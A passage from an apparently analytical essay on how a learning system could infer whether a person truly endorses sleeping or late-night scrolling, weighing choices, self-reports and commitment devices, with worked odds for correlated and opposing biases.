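in favour of the wrong account. Ten replies typically give odds of about 1,000 to 1, compared with 100 to 1 for ten answers about tonight in the original calculation. The learner has replaced one misspecified choice model with another and become even more confident in its mistake. It has also treated the replies as independent, although someone who gives the respectable answer on Monday will probably give it on Tuesday for the same reason.

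Letting the learner estimate how often people misreport does not solve the problem. A person who says "sleep" 80% of the time may endorse sleep and report it fairly reliably, or endorse scrolling and usually hide it.

Self-report is still worth using if the designer has better evidence about how people answer than about how they choose. Researchers can get such evidence for some kinds of self-report. In the gym study, people predicted that without payment they would make 11.5 visits in four weeks, but they made 7.2. Carrera and colleagues could measure this optimism because members swiped a card at the door, but there is no equivalent record of what a person endorses.

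Designers can test for particular distortions instead. They could randomly vary whether the person believes that anyone will see the reply, whether the question mentions health, and whether "sleep" comes first. If people say "sleep" much less often in private, the public answers partly reflect a wish to impress. If they say it just as often, that explanation becomes less likely, although people may also give flattering answers in private to think well of themselves. Such tests give designers a reason to trust a self-report model without first knowing whether the person is akratic.

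Measuring how people feel after each kind of night would avoid asking them to judge their own values. But Bernheim argues in separate work that attempts to measure well-being directly run into serious conceptual difficulties. A rating at breakfast also favours sleep, because the tiredness is present and last night's enjoyment is over.

### When several sources agree

None of these sources is conclusive, but several might be convincing together. Suppose the scroller chooses sleep a week ahead, buys the lock, wishes the desire for sleep would win, and says on reflection that sleep is better. Suppose also that each source points to the option the person endorses 80% of the time, and that their errors are independent. Each then favours sleep by 4 to 1, and the four together favour it by 4⁴ to 1, or 256 to 1.

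The calculation changes if the sources share a bias. Suppose one person in ten gives the respectable answer to every such question, whatever they endorse, and the other nine behave as before. The probability that all four sources favour sleep is now

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8⁴ = 0.469 if the person endorses sleep

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2⁴ = 0.101 if the person endorses scrolling

The odds in favour of sleep are only 4.6 to 1, and further agreement lowers them. If ten sources of this kind all favour sleep, the odds are about 2 to 1. Ten sources that each err a fifth of the time should rarely be unanimous, so their unanimity is mostly a sign that the person always gives the respectable answer.

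Agreement is much more informative when the likely biases point in opposite directions. Temptation pulls the choices at eleven towards immediate pleasure, and a wish to sound sensible pulls the week-ahead answers away from it. When the evening of advertisements loses in both, neither bias can easily explain the result. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion is appealing partly for this reason, since it requires agreement across every condition in the domain.

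On sleep against scrolling, though, the sources with opposite biases disagree. The four that agree all come from moments when the person is away from the temptation, and at those moments both the present-biased scroller and the contented one have reason to favour sleep. A designer who wants stronger evidence should look for a source in which a contented scroller would have little reason to favour sleep, such as an anonymous reply, or a lock that the person keeps paying for when nobody else knows about it.
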